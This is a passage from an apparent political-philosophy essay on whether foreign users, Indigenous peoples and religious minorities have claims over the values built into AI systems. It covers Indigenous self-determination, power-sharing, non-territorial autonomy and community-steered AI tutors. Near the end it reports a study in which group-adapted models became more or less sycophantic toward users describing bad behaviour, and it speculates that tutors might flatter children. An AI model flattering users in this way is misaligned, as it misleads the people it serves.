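A developer might reply that it forces nobody to use its model, which is a good answer to many complaints. One refusal is only a small inconvenience to the woman in Brisbane, because she can get her flyer from Grok 4 Fast, which refused no such request in the Oversight Board's test, or write it herself in twenty minutes.

The reply is weaker for people who don't choose the product. The girl in Nairobi uses the tutor her school picked, and her teachers may have picked it because it was free. Switching can be hard even for a rich company. According to IANS, DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, although other models may be easier to replace.

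People also have to notice a problem before they can avoid it. A refusal is obvious, but to detect a slightly kinder description of a government, a user would have to ask the same question in another language. Even then, changing products may not help, because the *Nature* study found similar patterns in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers train their models on the same internet text, or follow the same American rule in every market, their customers have less choice than they appear to have.

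If users abroad have good alternatives, nobody is coercing them, so they have no claim under the all-subjected principle. They could still have a claim on Goodin's view, which is concerned with effects, or on Christiano's, which holds that overlapping interests call for fair negotiation.

### Matching the remedy to the route

None of this gives users abroad a strong claim to vote on New York's laws. They have a better claim that legislators should avoid affecting them unnecessarily. Before passing an AI value law, a legislature could ask developers whether they can comply by using a local filter or system prompt, and word the law so that developers don't have to retrain the model for everyone. Users may find a filter easier to evade than values trained into a model. That risk may be acceptable for a rule about flattery, but not for one against helping people make biological weapons, which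 endanger people in every country.

Developers owe users an honest account of what restricts a model. The Oversight Board wants companies to notify people when a legal restriction has affected an answer and to name the country responsible. Companies would have to base the notice on their own records, since models' explanations of their refusals are unreliable. For a downloaded model, whoever builds it into a product could disclose which model it is and how it answers political questions in the languages customers use. The school in Nairobi could then compare tutors before choosing one.

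State influence through training data is harder to remove. Excluding government websites isn't enough, because Waight and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, while the rest had spread across the internet. Developers could test each model by asking the same political questions in many languages, publish the differences, and add independent sources where the answers favour whoever controls the press. That would help Chinese speakers in Brisbane without any government's consent.

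## Do Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim than other outvoted groups?

Unlike users abroad, Indigenous citizens usually have a vote on their country's AI laws, but in most states they are too few to win. Many also object that the state had no right to decide the matter at all, because their people governed themselves before the state existed and never agreed to stop.

Suppose British Columbia's legislature requires every AI tutor in the province to describe origin stories without endorsing any. A school run by the Saanich First Nations, a group of Indigenous communities on Vancouver Island, wants a tutor that teaches Saanich history as Saanich elders tell it. The elders could object that, as a small minority, they lose nearly every provincial vote. They could also argue that the Saanich are a distinct people, and that the province never had the right to decide what their elders teach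 their children.

The strict religious parents can make only the minority's claim. Winning more votes would satisfy that claim but not a people's claim. If the Saanich began to win half their votes in the legislature, they would no longer be a persistent minority, but they could still ask why the legislature was deciding for them. Hobbs similarly notes that where outvoted communities consider themselves nations, it is more accurate to speak of several peoples within one state.

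American law partly recognises the difference. A state generally can't regulate what a Native American tribe does among its own members on its reservation, though it can regulate a religious community's schools. But Congress can override a tribe's decisions, so this protection depends on a legislature in which the tribe has very few votes.

### Made into a minority

Christiano calls Indigenous peoples in countries such as Canada some of the clearest recent cases of persistent minorities. Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, objects that this leaves out how they became minorities. Canadian officials restricted who legally counted as a member of an Indigenous community, took children from their families and used schooling to break communal ties. They also criminalized the potlatch, a ceremonial feast central to the public life of many peoples on the Pacific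 coast. In Holder's view, governments "positioned" Indigenous peoples as persistent minorities to make it hard for them to have an effective voice.

Christiano's case for equal votes assumes a common world of closely linked interests. Holder replies that the Saanich share such a world with settlers only because the state forced them to share decisions they used to make alone. Holder, who describes herself as a settler, imagines telling her Saanich neighbours that house building on their land affects her interests. They could agree but answer that they weren't the ones who tied her interests to their decisions. She calls their position a double injustice because the state made them include outsiders in their decisions and the outsiders then outvoted them.

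Many of those outsiders did nothing wrong. Holder treats their entanglement with the Saanich as bad luck that somebody has to bear, and asks why it should fall on the people who have already been wronged. She concludes that if the relationship is colonial, members of First Nations have no duty to respect the decisions of Canadian institutions. Christiano's argument against that duty depends on their repeatedly losing votes, while Holder's would apply even if they sometimes won.

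Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that conquest publicly treats people as inferiors, and that the injustice continues when settlers' decisions deeply affect Native Americans, whose own decisions hardly affect settlers. He proposed partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation, the same remedy he offered for persistent minority status. He also conceded that his book does not explain how to repair past wrongs.

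But he doubted that repairing past wrongs should come before treating people justly now. Americans treated migrants from southern and eastern Europe very badly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet he thought few people saw a need for redress, largely because these groups had since come to be treated reasonably justly. He guessed that much of the interest in past wrongs against Native Americans would also fade if their present misery ended.

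The comparison with migrants is weak because they came to join American society and had no government of their own there to lose. A Saanich woman with a good income and a fair share of political victories would still have lost her people's control of its territory. Holder also considers the injustice ongoing because the structures that conquest created are still in place. She and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about what justice requires today. Christiano would give the Saanich enough influence over Canadian decisions and some autonomy, while Holder would start from Saanich authority and ask what outsiders can claim.

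Christiano's doubt is most persuasive about land, where restoring the old authority could harm people who have nowhere else to live. It is less persuasive about AI tutors, because what a Saanich school teaches Saanich children hardly affects anyone in Vancouver, while new housing affects a whole region. Someone who rejects Holder's view of land could still accept that the school should choose its own tutor.

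### Can an old injustice stop being one?

Jeremy Waldron, the critic of judicial review, has argued that time can do more than weaken a claim to redress, because changed circumstances can make an unjustly imposed arrangement just. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group unjustly forces its way into another's waterhole, and then a drought dries up all the others nearby. The invaders' children will die without the remaining water, so justice now requires the sharing that began by force. The original users may still deserve compensation for the invasion, but the sharing is no longer wrong, at least until the invaders can feasibly move elsewhere.

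Waldron applies this to New Zealand, where his own ancestors settled. The British Crown acquired more than half the country's land from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750, and an official tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and the settlers' descendants can't all go back to Europe. Waldron thinks apologies and at least symbolic compensation may still be due, but he rejects simply returning "titles and jurisdictions" to those who held them before.

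Waldron's argument works better for water than for teaching, because newcomers need land and water to live but don't need control of a Saanich tutor. In later work, he added that modern states do many things that nineteenth-century governments didn't, and that authority shouldn't revert to bodies unable to do them. Testing a powerful AI model for dangerous abilities might be one of these things, but deciding how a tutor explains Saanich history isn't. His argument would therefore leave room for shared rule, with Canada regulating safety and the Saanich regulating what their children learn about their own past.

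Christie, in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, writes that "as an Indigenous scholar" he can't productively engage with arguments of this kind. A philosopher who says that a taking of land was unjust, and that the injustice has since lapsed, needs views about what makes land someone's, how it can change hands and which later events matter. According to Christie, Waldron draws these views from European traditions, in which a person can gain a claim to land by working it or making it part of her life. Many Indigenous societies instead think of people and the rest of nature as having responsibilities to each other. On that understanding, a growing population might weaken a claim to own land without ending a duty to care for it.

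Christie also points out that there were few treaties in British Columbia, so most of the province is unceded. In *Delgamuukw* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that Indigenous communities could have held a substantial property right since the Crown asserted sovereignty. Governments and courts had denied for more than a century that any such right existed. This makes it harder to treat the dispossession as long over, although Christie thinks Waldron's followers could restate their argument to cover the denial.

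For most of his article, Christie describes how one side's standards drop out of the discussion when courts and scholars consider only the other side's. He mostly doesn't argue that Indigenous standards are better. His description casts doubt on Waldron's choice of which changes count, though it doesn't prove Waldron wrong about any particular piece of land. Waldron has since accepted that Indigenous understandings of people's ties to land should complement his account.

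A developer trying to write a neutral specification faces the same problem. If an AI tutor describes Canadian property rules as law and Saanich rules as beliefs, the developer may think the description is neutral, but a Saanich elder would see that it favors Canada.

### What the UN Declaration requires

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four had endorsed it by the end of 2010. The Declaration isn't a treaty, so it doesn't bind states by itself. A few states, including Canada, have passed laws to put it into effect. Five of its articles are directly relevant to the imagined law in British Columbia.

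| Article | What it provides | What the Saanich could ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Self-determination, the right to decide freely on their political status and development | Recognition that they are a people, not just a group of voters |
| 4 | Self-government in internal and local affairs, and ways to pay for it | Their own rules for their school's tutor |
| 18 | A part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose | Talks with people the Saanich picked, not people the province picked |
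| 19 | Good-faith consultation to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to laws that may affect them | Talks before the legislature votes |
| 31 | Control of their heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including oral traditions | A say over whether developers may train models on elders' stories |

Articles 3 and 4 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognize rights to self-determination and self-government, which Indigenous peoples claim as peoples rather than as outvoted minorities. Articles 18 and 19 cover taking part in decisions and being consulted for consent before the state adopts laws that may affect them. These rights would help any persistent minority, but the Declaration gives them only to Indigenous peoples. Under Article 46, none of the rights in the Declaration can be used to break up a state.

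Consent is free if nobody uses pressure or manipulation to obtain it. It is prior if the state asks before it decides, early enough for the people to discuss the matter in their own way. It is informed if they know what the measure would do and what its risks are. The people must also be able to refuse for their agreement to count as consent.

Lawyers disagree about what a state must do when an Indigenous people refuses consent. Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids moving them off their land without their consent, but Article 19 requires states to consult "in order to obtain" it, which makes consent the aim of the consultation. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that this wording gives them no general veto. He thought that the more serious the effect on a people, the stronger the presumption that a state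 shouldn't go ahead without its consent. That presumption would be stronger for a ban on teaching Saanich history as true, which would have a serious effect, than for a rule about spam, which probably wouldn't.

AI makes these conditions harder to meet. A legislature can't consult a people about a side effect it hasn't noticed, like the one New York's chatbot law probably has on believing tutors. Consent is also hard to withdraw. A developer can delete a recording of an elder from its files, but removing what a model learned from it may require retraining the model, so asking beforehand matters more than for a museum exhibit.

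The Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, have some of the best-developed institutions for such talks. Sámi voters elect their own parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. Norway's authorities must consult the Sámi Parliament about laws and decisions that may directly affect Sámi interests, and must try to reach agreement. If the talks fail, the national parliament can still pass the law. If Norway wanted to require public chatbots to stay neutral in disputes between reindeer herders and wind farms, the Sámi Parliament could insist on being heard but couldn't block the rule. This arrangement is close to Christiano's strong consultation rights, but it gives the Sámi much less than Holder's view would, since she holds that outsiders may have no right to a say.

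### Australia's vote on a Voice

Indigenous Australians hoped for a weaker arrangement than Norway's. On 14 October 2023, Australians voted on whether to establish the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice in the constitution. This body could have made representations to parliament and the government, which would have been free to ignore them. The change needed a majority nationally and in at least four of the six states. The Australian Electoral Commission's *2023 Referendum* (2023) records that 60.06 percent voted No and that no state had a Yes majority.

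Most Indigenous voters probably supported the Voice, though nobody knows exactly how many. Polls put their support at 80 to 83 percent in early 2023 and 59 percent in late September, according to The Tally Room's *The Indigenous vote in rural electorates*. In Lingiari, which covers most of the Northern Territory, only about 40 percent of residents are Indigenous. Remote polling stations there, where most voters are Indigenous, voted 73 percent Yes, while most other areas voted No. Commentators pointed out that electorates with many Indigenous residents had voted No, but as Lingiari shows, those totals can include many non-Indigenous voters. Beaumont (2023), in *Indigenous Australians supported Voice referendum by large margins*, cites an analysis that found an average Yes vote of 63 percent at polling places in areas where at least half the population was Indigenous. These results don't show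 how Indigenous people in the big cities voted, because officials counted their ballots together with everyone else's.

The Voice was a remedy for a group too small to win votes, but it needed approval in a national vote. Indigenous people make up about 3 percent of Australia's population. If about 60 percent of them voted Yes, unanimous support would have added only 1.2 percentage points to a Yes vote that fell ten points short.

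Some Indigenous Australians opposed the Voice. The Blak Sovereign Movement (2023) objected that a powerless advisory body would let the government claim that Indigenous people had accepted its rule. Parliament would have decided the Voice's composition and powers, and a small group would have spoken for more than 350 nations. The movement also rejected the referendum, because the 97 percent who aren't Indigenous would decide what was good for the 3 percent who are. NIRS's *Black sovereignty movement holds meeting at Parliament House* quotes Senator Lidia Thorpe, a prominent supporter of the movement, as saying that "we have never agreed to be governed by the colonial Australian government". Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, another Indigenous senator, opposed the Voice for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that it would divide Australians by race.

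A win rate can't measure the movement's complaint. An auditor would record a win for an Indigenous woman who voted No because she rejects Australia's authority over her people, even though the majority made a decision she believes it had no right to make.

### A treaty that one side can repeal

The state of Victoria went further than the Voice. Its Statewide Treaty Act of 2025 created Gellung Warl, a representative body for First Peoples that started work on 1 May 2026. Its elected assembly may make rules and standards on certain matters that directly affect First Peoples, according to the Victorian Government's *What Treaty delivers*. An AI tutor's account of Aboriginal history would directly affect First Peoples, but the assembly can make rules only on matters the Act specifies.

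Victoria's parliament put the body in an ordinary law, outside the state's constitution (AAP, *Treaty on election ballot as opposition vow 'tear down'*), although the word "treaty" suggests an agreement that neither side can cancel alone. The same article reports that the opposition promised to move to repeal that law within 100 days of taking office. The opposition ended 12 years of Labor government on 28 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria*, 2026), and the new premier, Jess Wilson, has confirmed the plan to repeal the treaty (Brennan, *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room*, 2026).

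Wilson's coalition has proposed a First Nations department instead, according to SBS's *Victorian Coalition pledges to tear up Treaty laws if elected in 2026*. The department might spend money well and serve people's interests, but it would answer to a minister, whereas First Peoples elect the assembly. If Christiano is right that every significant group needs some minimum of input, good services wouldn't replace that input.

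### Data, answers and values

Indigenous groups working on AI have mostly relied on the people's claim, but they differ in what they want to control. A people might claim control of data, such as recordings of its elders. It might also claim control of any model's output about that people, whoever the user is, or of the values of the systems its own members use, as the Saanich school does.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Scientists already had principles for making data easy to find and reuse, and the alliance wanted to add that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. The principles cover data about a people as well as data it produces, so they could apply to a health survey or a database of place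 names. They have no legal force unless a government, university or company adopts them.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls Māori speech data in practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used this speech to build software that transcribes Māori. It refused to sell the recordings to outside companies, and it shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which limits use to projects that benefit Māori. Because Te Hiku builds its own tools, it can also choose their values.

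But a licence covers only the recordings Te Hiku holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI listed 1,381 of those hours as Māori, several times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Te Hiku's staff objected that OpenAI had taken a people's language without asking. Whisper could transcribe Māori, at least roughly, regardless of what Te Hiku decided about its own archive.

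The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) makes the broadest claim. Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of Hawaiian and Samoan descent, edited the paper, which came out of workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. Under its guidelines, developers should design systems with particular communities, follow those communities' protocols, respect their control of data, and recognise that all computing reflects some culture's values. On that view, a supposedly neutral tutor reflects its makers' culture, and a community needs to shape the system's design as well as its data.

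*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an earlier essay by some of the contributors, draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to consider whether people should treat AI systems as relatives. A law requiring chatbots to deny having feelings would favor one answer to that question. People who see AI systems as relatives would be outvoted, along with the small group that thinks these systems might have feelings, but a Lakota school could also argue that the state shouldn't decide how Lakota children learn to relate to machines.

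Official responses have been more cautious. In August 2025 the United Nations made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples and called for Indigenous people to take part in developing and governing the technology. That year, New Zealand's privacy commissioner issued a binding code on facial recognition and other biometric systems. Organisations must consider a system's cultural effects on Māori before using it, but they don't need Māori consent.

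| | Control of data | Control of answers about the people | Control of the values of systems they use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARE principles | Yes | Only through the data | No |
| Te Hiku Media | Yes, of its own recordings | No | Yes, in tools it builds |
| 2020 position paper | Yes | Partly, through joint design | Yes |
| UN statement, 2025 | Participation only | Participation only | Participation only |
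| New Zealand's code, 2025 | A duty to consider effects on Māori | No | A duty to consider effects on Māori |
| Victoria's assembly, 2026 | Only if the Act covers it | Only if the Act covers it | Only if the Act covers it |

An Indigenous people's claim to control the values of its own AI systems is the strongest of the three, because it concerns the people's internal affairs and places little burden on outsiders. The claim to data is nearly as strong for an elder's recordings or sacred knowledge, which Article 31 covers. It is weaker for facts that outsiders recorded independently, such as a weather station's measurements on Indigenous land.

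Giving a people control over every model's answers about them is much harder to defend. A tourist may have no right to learn the details of a ceremony reserved for initiates. But if a student in Melbourne asks a chatbot whether a people's leaders handled mining money honestly, leaders who could control the answer could hide criticism from the student and from their own people. A right to correct false statements and publish their own account would protect the people against distortion without letting their leaders suppress criticism.

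### Who speaks for a people?

Someone has to exercise any of these forms of control, and members of a people may disagree about who should. The position paper deliberately does not present a single Indigenous view, because Indigenous knowledge belongs to particular peoples and places. A developer that consulted one national body and then announced "the Indigenous view" of how a tutor should teach history would repeat what the Blak Sovereign Movement disliked about the Voice.

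Membership can be just as contested. Finland's Sámi Parliament and the country's courts disagreed for years about who could vote in Sámi elections. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Finland had violated Sámi rights when its highest administrative court added people to the electoral roll against the Sámi Parliament's wishes. Finland's national parliament did not change the rules until 2025. Even reforms that strengthen Sámi self-government need the approval of a legislature in which the Sámi are a tiny minority.

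Holder accepts that self-determination gives a people power over members who never chose to join it. In her view, it protects their interest in deciding together on rules that everyone in the group has to follow. So if British Columbia left the choice of tutor to the Saanich, a Saanich mother who wanted a neutral one for her daughter might lose that vote and every later one. She couldn't use the Saanich claim to self-determination against her own people, but she could make the same complaint against them that the religious parents make against their legislature.

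## Could outvoted groups set AI values for themselves?

Indigenous peoples can claim authority over their own AI systems because they governed themselves before the state existed. The strict religious parents have no such history, but a legislature could still let them decide what a tutor tells their own children. Hobbs lists leaving some issues to the group itself as one of several remedies for outvoted groups. Several European countries have done this with schools and languages.

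### Sharing power in four parts

Arend Lijphart studied divided countries whose leaders chose to govern together, a system he called consociational democracy. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) describes its four parts: all the important groups share the government, each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible, groups get seats and public jobs in proportion to their size, and each group can veto decisions on its most vital interests. Belgium has all four, and each has a possible counterpart for AI.

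| Part | In Belgium | For AI rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared executive | Equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister | Each large group has a member on the board of the agency that enforces AI rules |
| Group autonomy | Each language community runs its own schools | A community body writes the specification that a system follows for enrolled members |
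| Proportionality | Proportional elections to parliament | A group with one voter in twelve gets two of the 24 seats on a standards body |
| Mutual veto | Three-quarters of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill | A group can suspend a rule that affects its identity |

With two seats of 24, the religious parents could still lose every vote 22 to 2. A veto would give them more power, but Belgium's version, known as the alarm bell, mainly delays bills. It suspends a bill for 30 days while the cabinet, where the two language groups are equally represented, looks for a compromise. A similar pause for AI rules would give legislators time to learn about side effects they had missed. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) accept minority vetoes that protect basic rights or the democratic process, but not ones that permanently block ordinary laws, so a pause is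 easier to defend on their terms than a right to block.

Autonomy would do the most for the parents because the general vote would no longer decide the values of their children's AI tutor. The Netherlands did something similar in 1917, when a settlement between religious and secular parties gave religious schools the same public funding as state schools.

Power-sharing has a mixed record. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, credit it with long periods of stability in Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium, but not in Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji or Malaysia. Eight countries are too few to show why the results differed. Lijphart says leaders mostly agreed to share power at times of great tension, when the alternative might have been violence. The religious community threatens nobody, so the majority has no such reason to share power with it.

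### A law that follows the person

Belgium's communities mostly govern territories, so their model wouldn't help a group whose members live all over the state. Karl Renner, an Austrian Social Democrat who later became chancellor, proposed a solution in 1899. In the Habsburg Empire, Germans, Czechs, Poles and others lived side by side and fought over whose language each province should use. In *State and nation*, Renner blamed the territorial principle, under which newcomers are told that "you are subject to my domination, my law and my language".

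Renner wanted to replace it with the personality principle, under which people belong to a self-governing community wherever they live. Judges in Charlemagne's empire had asked each party to a dispute which people's law they lived by, and then applied it. Churches still worked this way in Renner's time. Lemberg (now Lviv) had three archbishops of different denominations, each responsible for his own believers. Under Renner's plan, every adult would declare a nationality and officials would enter it in a register. The people on each register would then elect councils that could run schools and tax their members.

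Renner's colleague Otto Bauer developed the idea in a 1907 book. According to Czerwińska-Schupp's *Otto Bauer (1881–1938)*, Bauer rejected the territorial principle because people migrate and local majorities could absorb minorities. But by 1908 he also saw technical and legal difficulties with the alternative. Political scientists now call such arrangements non-territorial autonomy.

In *Political autonomy or cultural minority rights?*, Bauböck (2004) doubts that languages can survive this way. A religion needs only a community of believers, but speakers of a language also need officials, employers and shopkeepers who understand them. AI systems may narrow this difference slightly, since members of a scattered group can now have a tutor in their language wherever they live, but these systems don't give them a reason to use the language at work.

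Renner also expected each nation to treat its local minorities well, because it would itself be a minority elsewhere and would fear retaliation. The religious community is a minority everywhere in the state, so it would need legal protection instead.

### Estonia's councils and Belgium's schools

Estonia came closest to Renner's plan. Its law of February 1925 let Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other ethnic minority of more than 3,000 people elect a council, as Smith (2016) explains in *Estonia*. Officials listed everyone they had recorded as a member of the group, and people then had two months to add or remove their names. At least half the group had to be on the register, and at least half of those registered had to vote. The council could run schools, make rules for the group's members and tax them.

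Germans made up 1.7 percent of the population. The census had counted 11,989 German adults, and 11,562 people registered. About 67 percent of them voted in October 1925. Jews, 0.4 percent of the population, elected a council the next year with a turnout of 71 percent. The German council made elementary schooling in German free and reported in 1928 that registered parents saved money even after paying the council's tax. The share of Jewish pupils who attended schools run by the Jewish council rose from 33 percent in the mid-1920s to 56 percent in 1935.

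The Jewish council's majority also voted to teach in Hebrew at a secondary school in Tallinn. Parents who preferred Yiddish started a private school, which the council refused to include in its network. Later, when the council gained the sole right to decide whether registered families could move their children to other schools, some parents left the register. The Estonian Jewish Museum's *Jewish Cultural Autonomy in Estonia and Its European Significance* gives a more favorable account, in which autonomy allowed Hebrew and Yiddish institutions to coexist. But they coexisted partly because unhappy parents could leave.

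The state kept control throughout. The Ministry of Education approved the councils' decisions on schools and oversaw their choice of textbooks. By the early 1930s, amid press claims of Nazi influence, it was checking German schools' history books more closely. Konstantin Päts had once championed the law, but after he suspended democracy in 1934, the councils lost much of their power. A new rule required every child with an Estonian parent to attend an Estonian-language school, whatever the family wanted.

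Belgium combines territory and personal choice. Constitutional reforms from 1970 onwards created Dutch-, French- and German-speaking communities, which took over culture and later schools. In most of the country, a family's address determines which community provides its schools, so French speakers in Antwerp can't expect a public school in French. In Brussels, both the Dutch- and French-speaking communities run schools, and parents choose between them. Nobody has to register as Flemish or Francophone, and a family can send one child to each kind of school. Dutch speakers also have 17 of the 89 seats in the Brussels parliament, however many of them live there.

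For AI tutors, Brussels is a better model than Estonia, because parents there choose a service for their child without having to declare which group they belong to. But Belgium's arrangements can also cause political deadlock. After the 2010 election, its parties took about a year and a half to form a government, largely because they disagreed about language rights around Brussels and further reform of the state.

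### A tutor with two rulebooks

Suppose 50,000 of the 600,000 voters in the religious community's state belong to the community. The legislature keeps its neutral tutor as the default but lets the community write the rules for answers about history and family life.

Parents would enrol each child separately for each subject, so a family could choose the community's lessons on history and the state's lessons on family life. They could withdraw a child at any time, and from the age of fourteen a pupil would also have to agree. The school would send the tutor a code for the chosen rulebook without recording the family's religion.

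The legislature would write a short set of core rules that applies to every child. Tutors could not state falsehoods about documented events or the law, and they would have to tell a child who reports abuse how to get help. An elected community council would write everything else. It might decide that the tutor should describe the founders' migration as guided by God and teach marriage as a lifelong duty. Where members disagree, for example about whether mothers should take paid work, the council could write two versions and let families pick one.

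Conflicts would start with particular questions. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks whether her mother may get a divorce. The tutor can explain that the faith forbids it, but the core also requires it to say that civil law allows it. She then asks whether the community's leaders once opposed votes for women. They did, but the council has told the tutor to avoid the subject. When it does, the girl complains, but the core bans false statements and has no rule about silence.

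Her complaint would go first to the council, which would have ten days to answer, and then to a panel. A judge would chair the panel, and the council and the education department would each choose one member. Complaints about safety would go straight to the panel. The panel might rule that the tutor needn't raise the subject but has to answer a direct question truthfully. The council could appeal too, such as when the department tried to extend the core to cover the meaning of marriage. An independent panel would be fairer than the arrangement in Estonia, where ministries both supervised the councils and ruled on their decisions.

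The core is the weak point because the majority writes it and could expand it until the council had nothing left to decide. Belgium protects its most sensitive language laws by requiring a majority in each language group as well as two-thirds of all votes. The legislature could likewise require the council's consent for any addition to the core, except in an emergency.

An American state would also face constitutional limits. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that let churches veto nearby liquor licences, and in 1994 it struck down a school district that New York had created for a village of strictly religious Jews. A state would probably be safer letting any association of parents publish a rulebook than giving official powers to one faith.

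### How well can a model follow a community?

Software that would let outvoted groups do this exists in outline. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that connects a general model to small models representing particular communities. A developer can add a new community without retraining the general model. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) distinguishes three aims for such systems: presenting a range of reasonable views, reproducing the distribution of views in a population, and faithfully adopting one specified view. The religious parents want the third, which researchers call steerable pluralism.

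Models have so far been poor at inferring a group's views. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models descriptions of Reddit communities and asked which of about four replies each community would prefer. The best model was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for smaller communities.

Training helps, though less than a council might hope. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small open-weight models to 13 American groups, such as Republicans and people with low incomes. The test below uses questions on which the groups' most common answers differed.

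| Method | Model picked its group's most common answer |
| --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 29% |
| One-line instruction naming the group | 30% |
| Training on the group's preferred answers | 38% |
| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 41% |

The last method improved the match for every group, but it also widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups on every dimension the researchers studied. The widening was clear for politics, gender and marital status. Training also changed behaviour it did not target. Models adapted to Democrats generally became more likely to affirm people who described their own bad behaviour, while models adapted to Republicans became less likely to do so. A religious council that trained a tutor to give the answers it wanted about marriage might also make the tutor more likely to flatter children.

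Both studies used models weaker than today's best. More importantly, the studies tested whether models could reproduce a group's opinions, whereas a council would write its answers down. A detailed rulebook would leave the model less to guess, but no rulebook covers every question a child might ask. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that naming an identity in a prompt can produce outsiders' stereotypes of a group instead of its members' views. A developer should therefore give the tutor the community's rules and worked examples, not just tell it that the child belongs to a strict sect.

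Comparing answers is not a sufficient test. *Whose Alignment?* found that models could give similarly accurate answers while differing greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of reaching decisions. An AI tutor might pass the council's test questions for the wrong reasons and fail on a new one, so the council should keep some unusual questions secret until the test.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write disagreement into a single specification. Each provision is settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, and a developer can offer a minority version as a legitimate setting. If the same group's view were always the minority version, the paper would treat that as a sign of failure.

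Beltoft and colleagues have a committee decide which provisions count as contested, and in their simulation half its votes are enough. A group that always loses could therefore also lose the vote on whether its disagreement deserves a minority version. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, half of it developers whom the researchers assumed to be honest. The process kept out nearly all harmful provisions until more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to insert them. But the researchers decided in advance which provisions were harmful, which is what the religious parents and the majority disagree about. Nobody has yet tried the process with real citizens.

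### Rules that need one answer

Some AI rules don't work if groups can opt out. If one community's model explained how to make a nerve agent, anyone could enrol or borrow an account, and the victims could live anywhere. The same applies to help with hacking or fraud. No council should control those rules, even if its members sincerely disagree with them.

Effects on outsiders also limit autonomy when the danger is smaller. The council may have the tutor teach that other faiths are mistaken, since believers of every kind think so, but it may not have the tutor teach children to cheat or attack their neighbours. A history course that describes the neighbours as enemies without recommending any action is a hard case between these two. Estonia's inspections of textbooks addressed a real risk, but they also gave officials a tool against a minority they distrusted. Before intervening, the panel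 could require evidence that a lesson encouraged harm.

Public services are indivisible for a different reason. A tax agency's chatbot has to give everyone the same account of who owes what, and an election office's has to give everyone the same polling date. The chatbots can answer in each person's language, but a community can't change the content of the answers. A public clinic's chatbot could add a note on fasting for religious patients, but it should give everyone the same safe dose.

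### Would separate tutors freeze divisions?

Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who studied ethnic conflict, objected that power-sharing rewards leaders for speaking only to their own group. He preferred election rules that make politicians seek votes from other groups. Brian Barry warned in 1975 that Lijphart's power-sharing model could make ethnic conflicts worse.

Belgium gives them some support. Its main national parties split along language lines between 1968 and 1978, so most voters now choose only among parties from their own language group. But the first split came before the 1970 reform, so autonomy can't be the only cause. Bauböck finds clearer harm in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, where people declare a language group in the census and public jobs are divided among the groups in proportion to their size. He argues that this has deepened segregation.

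In South Tyrol, the language group people declare affects their chance of getting a job, so they have reason to care which group everyone belongs to. Enrolling for an AI tutor should therefore bring no benefit beyond the tutor itself. Renner wanted each citizen to choose exactly one nation, but a tutor can combine one body's rules on religion with another's on language. Children from different groups could also take the same course on how the state's institutions work and learn mathematics in the same classrooms.

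Barry later objected more sharply to exemptions for minorities. In his view, a good reason for a law is usually a good reason to apply it to everyone, and if exemptions would do no harm, the law may be unnecessary. Here, this suggests the state should let every family choose any tutor that meets the core, with no special rights for registered groups. That would be simpler, and the religious parents could accept it. But families would then depend on what developers chose to sell, whereas a council can commission a tutor that no company would make for one family.

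### Protecting members from their own group

Autonomy gives more power to a group's leaders, and some members may need protection from them. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that many cultural practices control women within the family, and that the people who speak for a group are often its older men. The religious council deals mainly with family life, so her objection applies directly to it.

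Estonia's thresholds would make this worse. Only 25,000 of the community's 50,000 adults would have to register, and 12,500 of those would have to vote. About 6,250 people, an eighth of the adults, could then elect a majority of the council. The legislature could require a higher turnout and guarantee that people who disagree with the council keep access to the neutral tutor at no cost.

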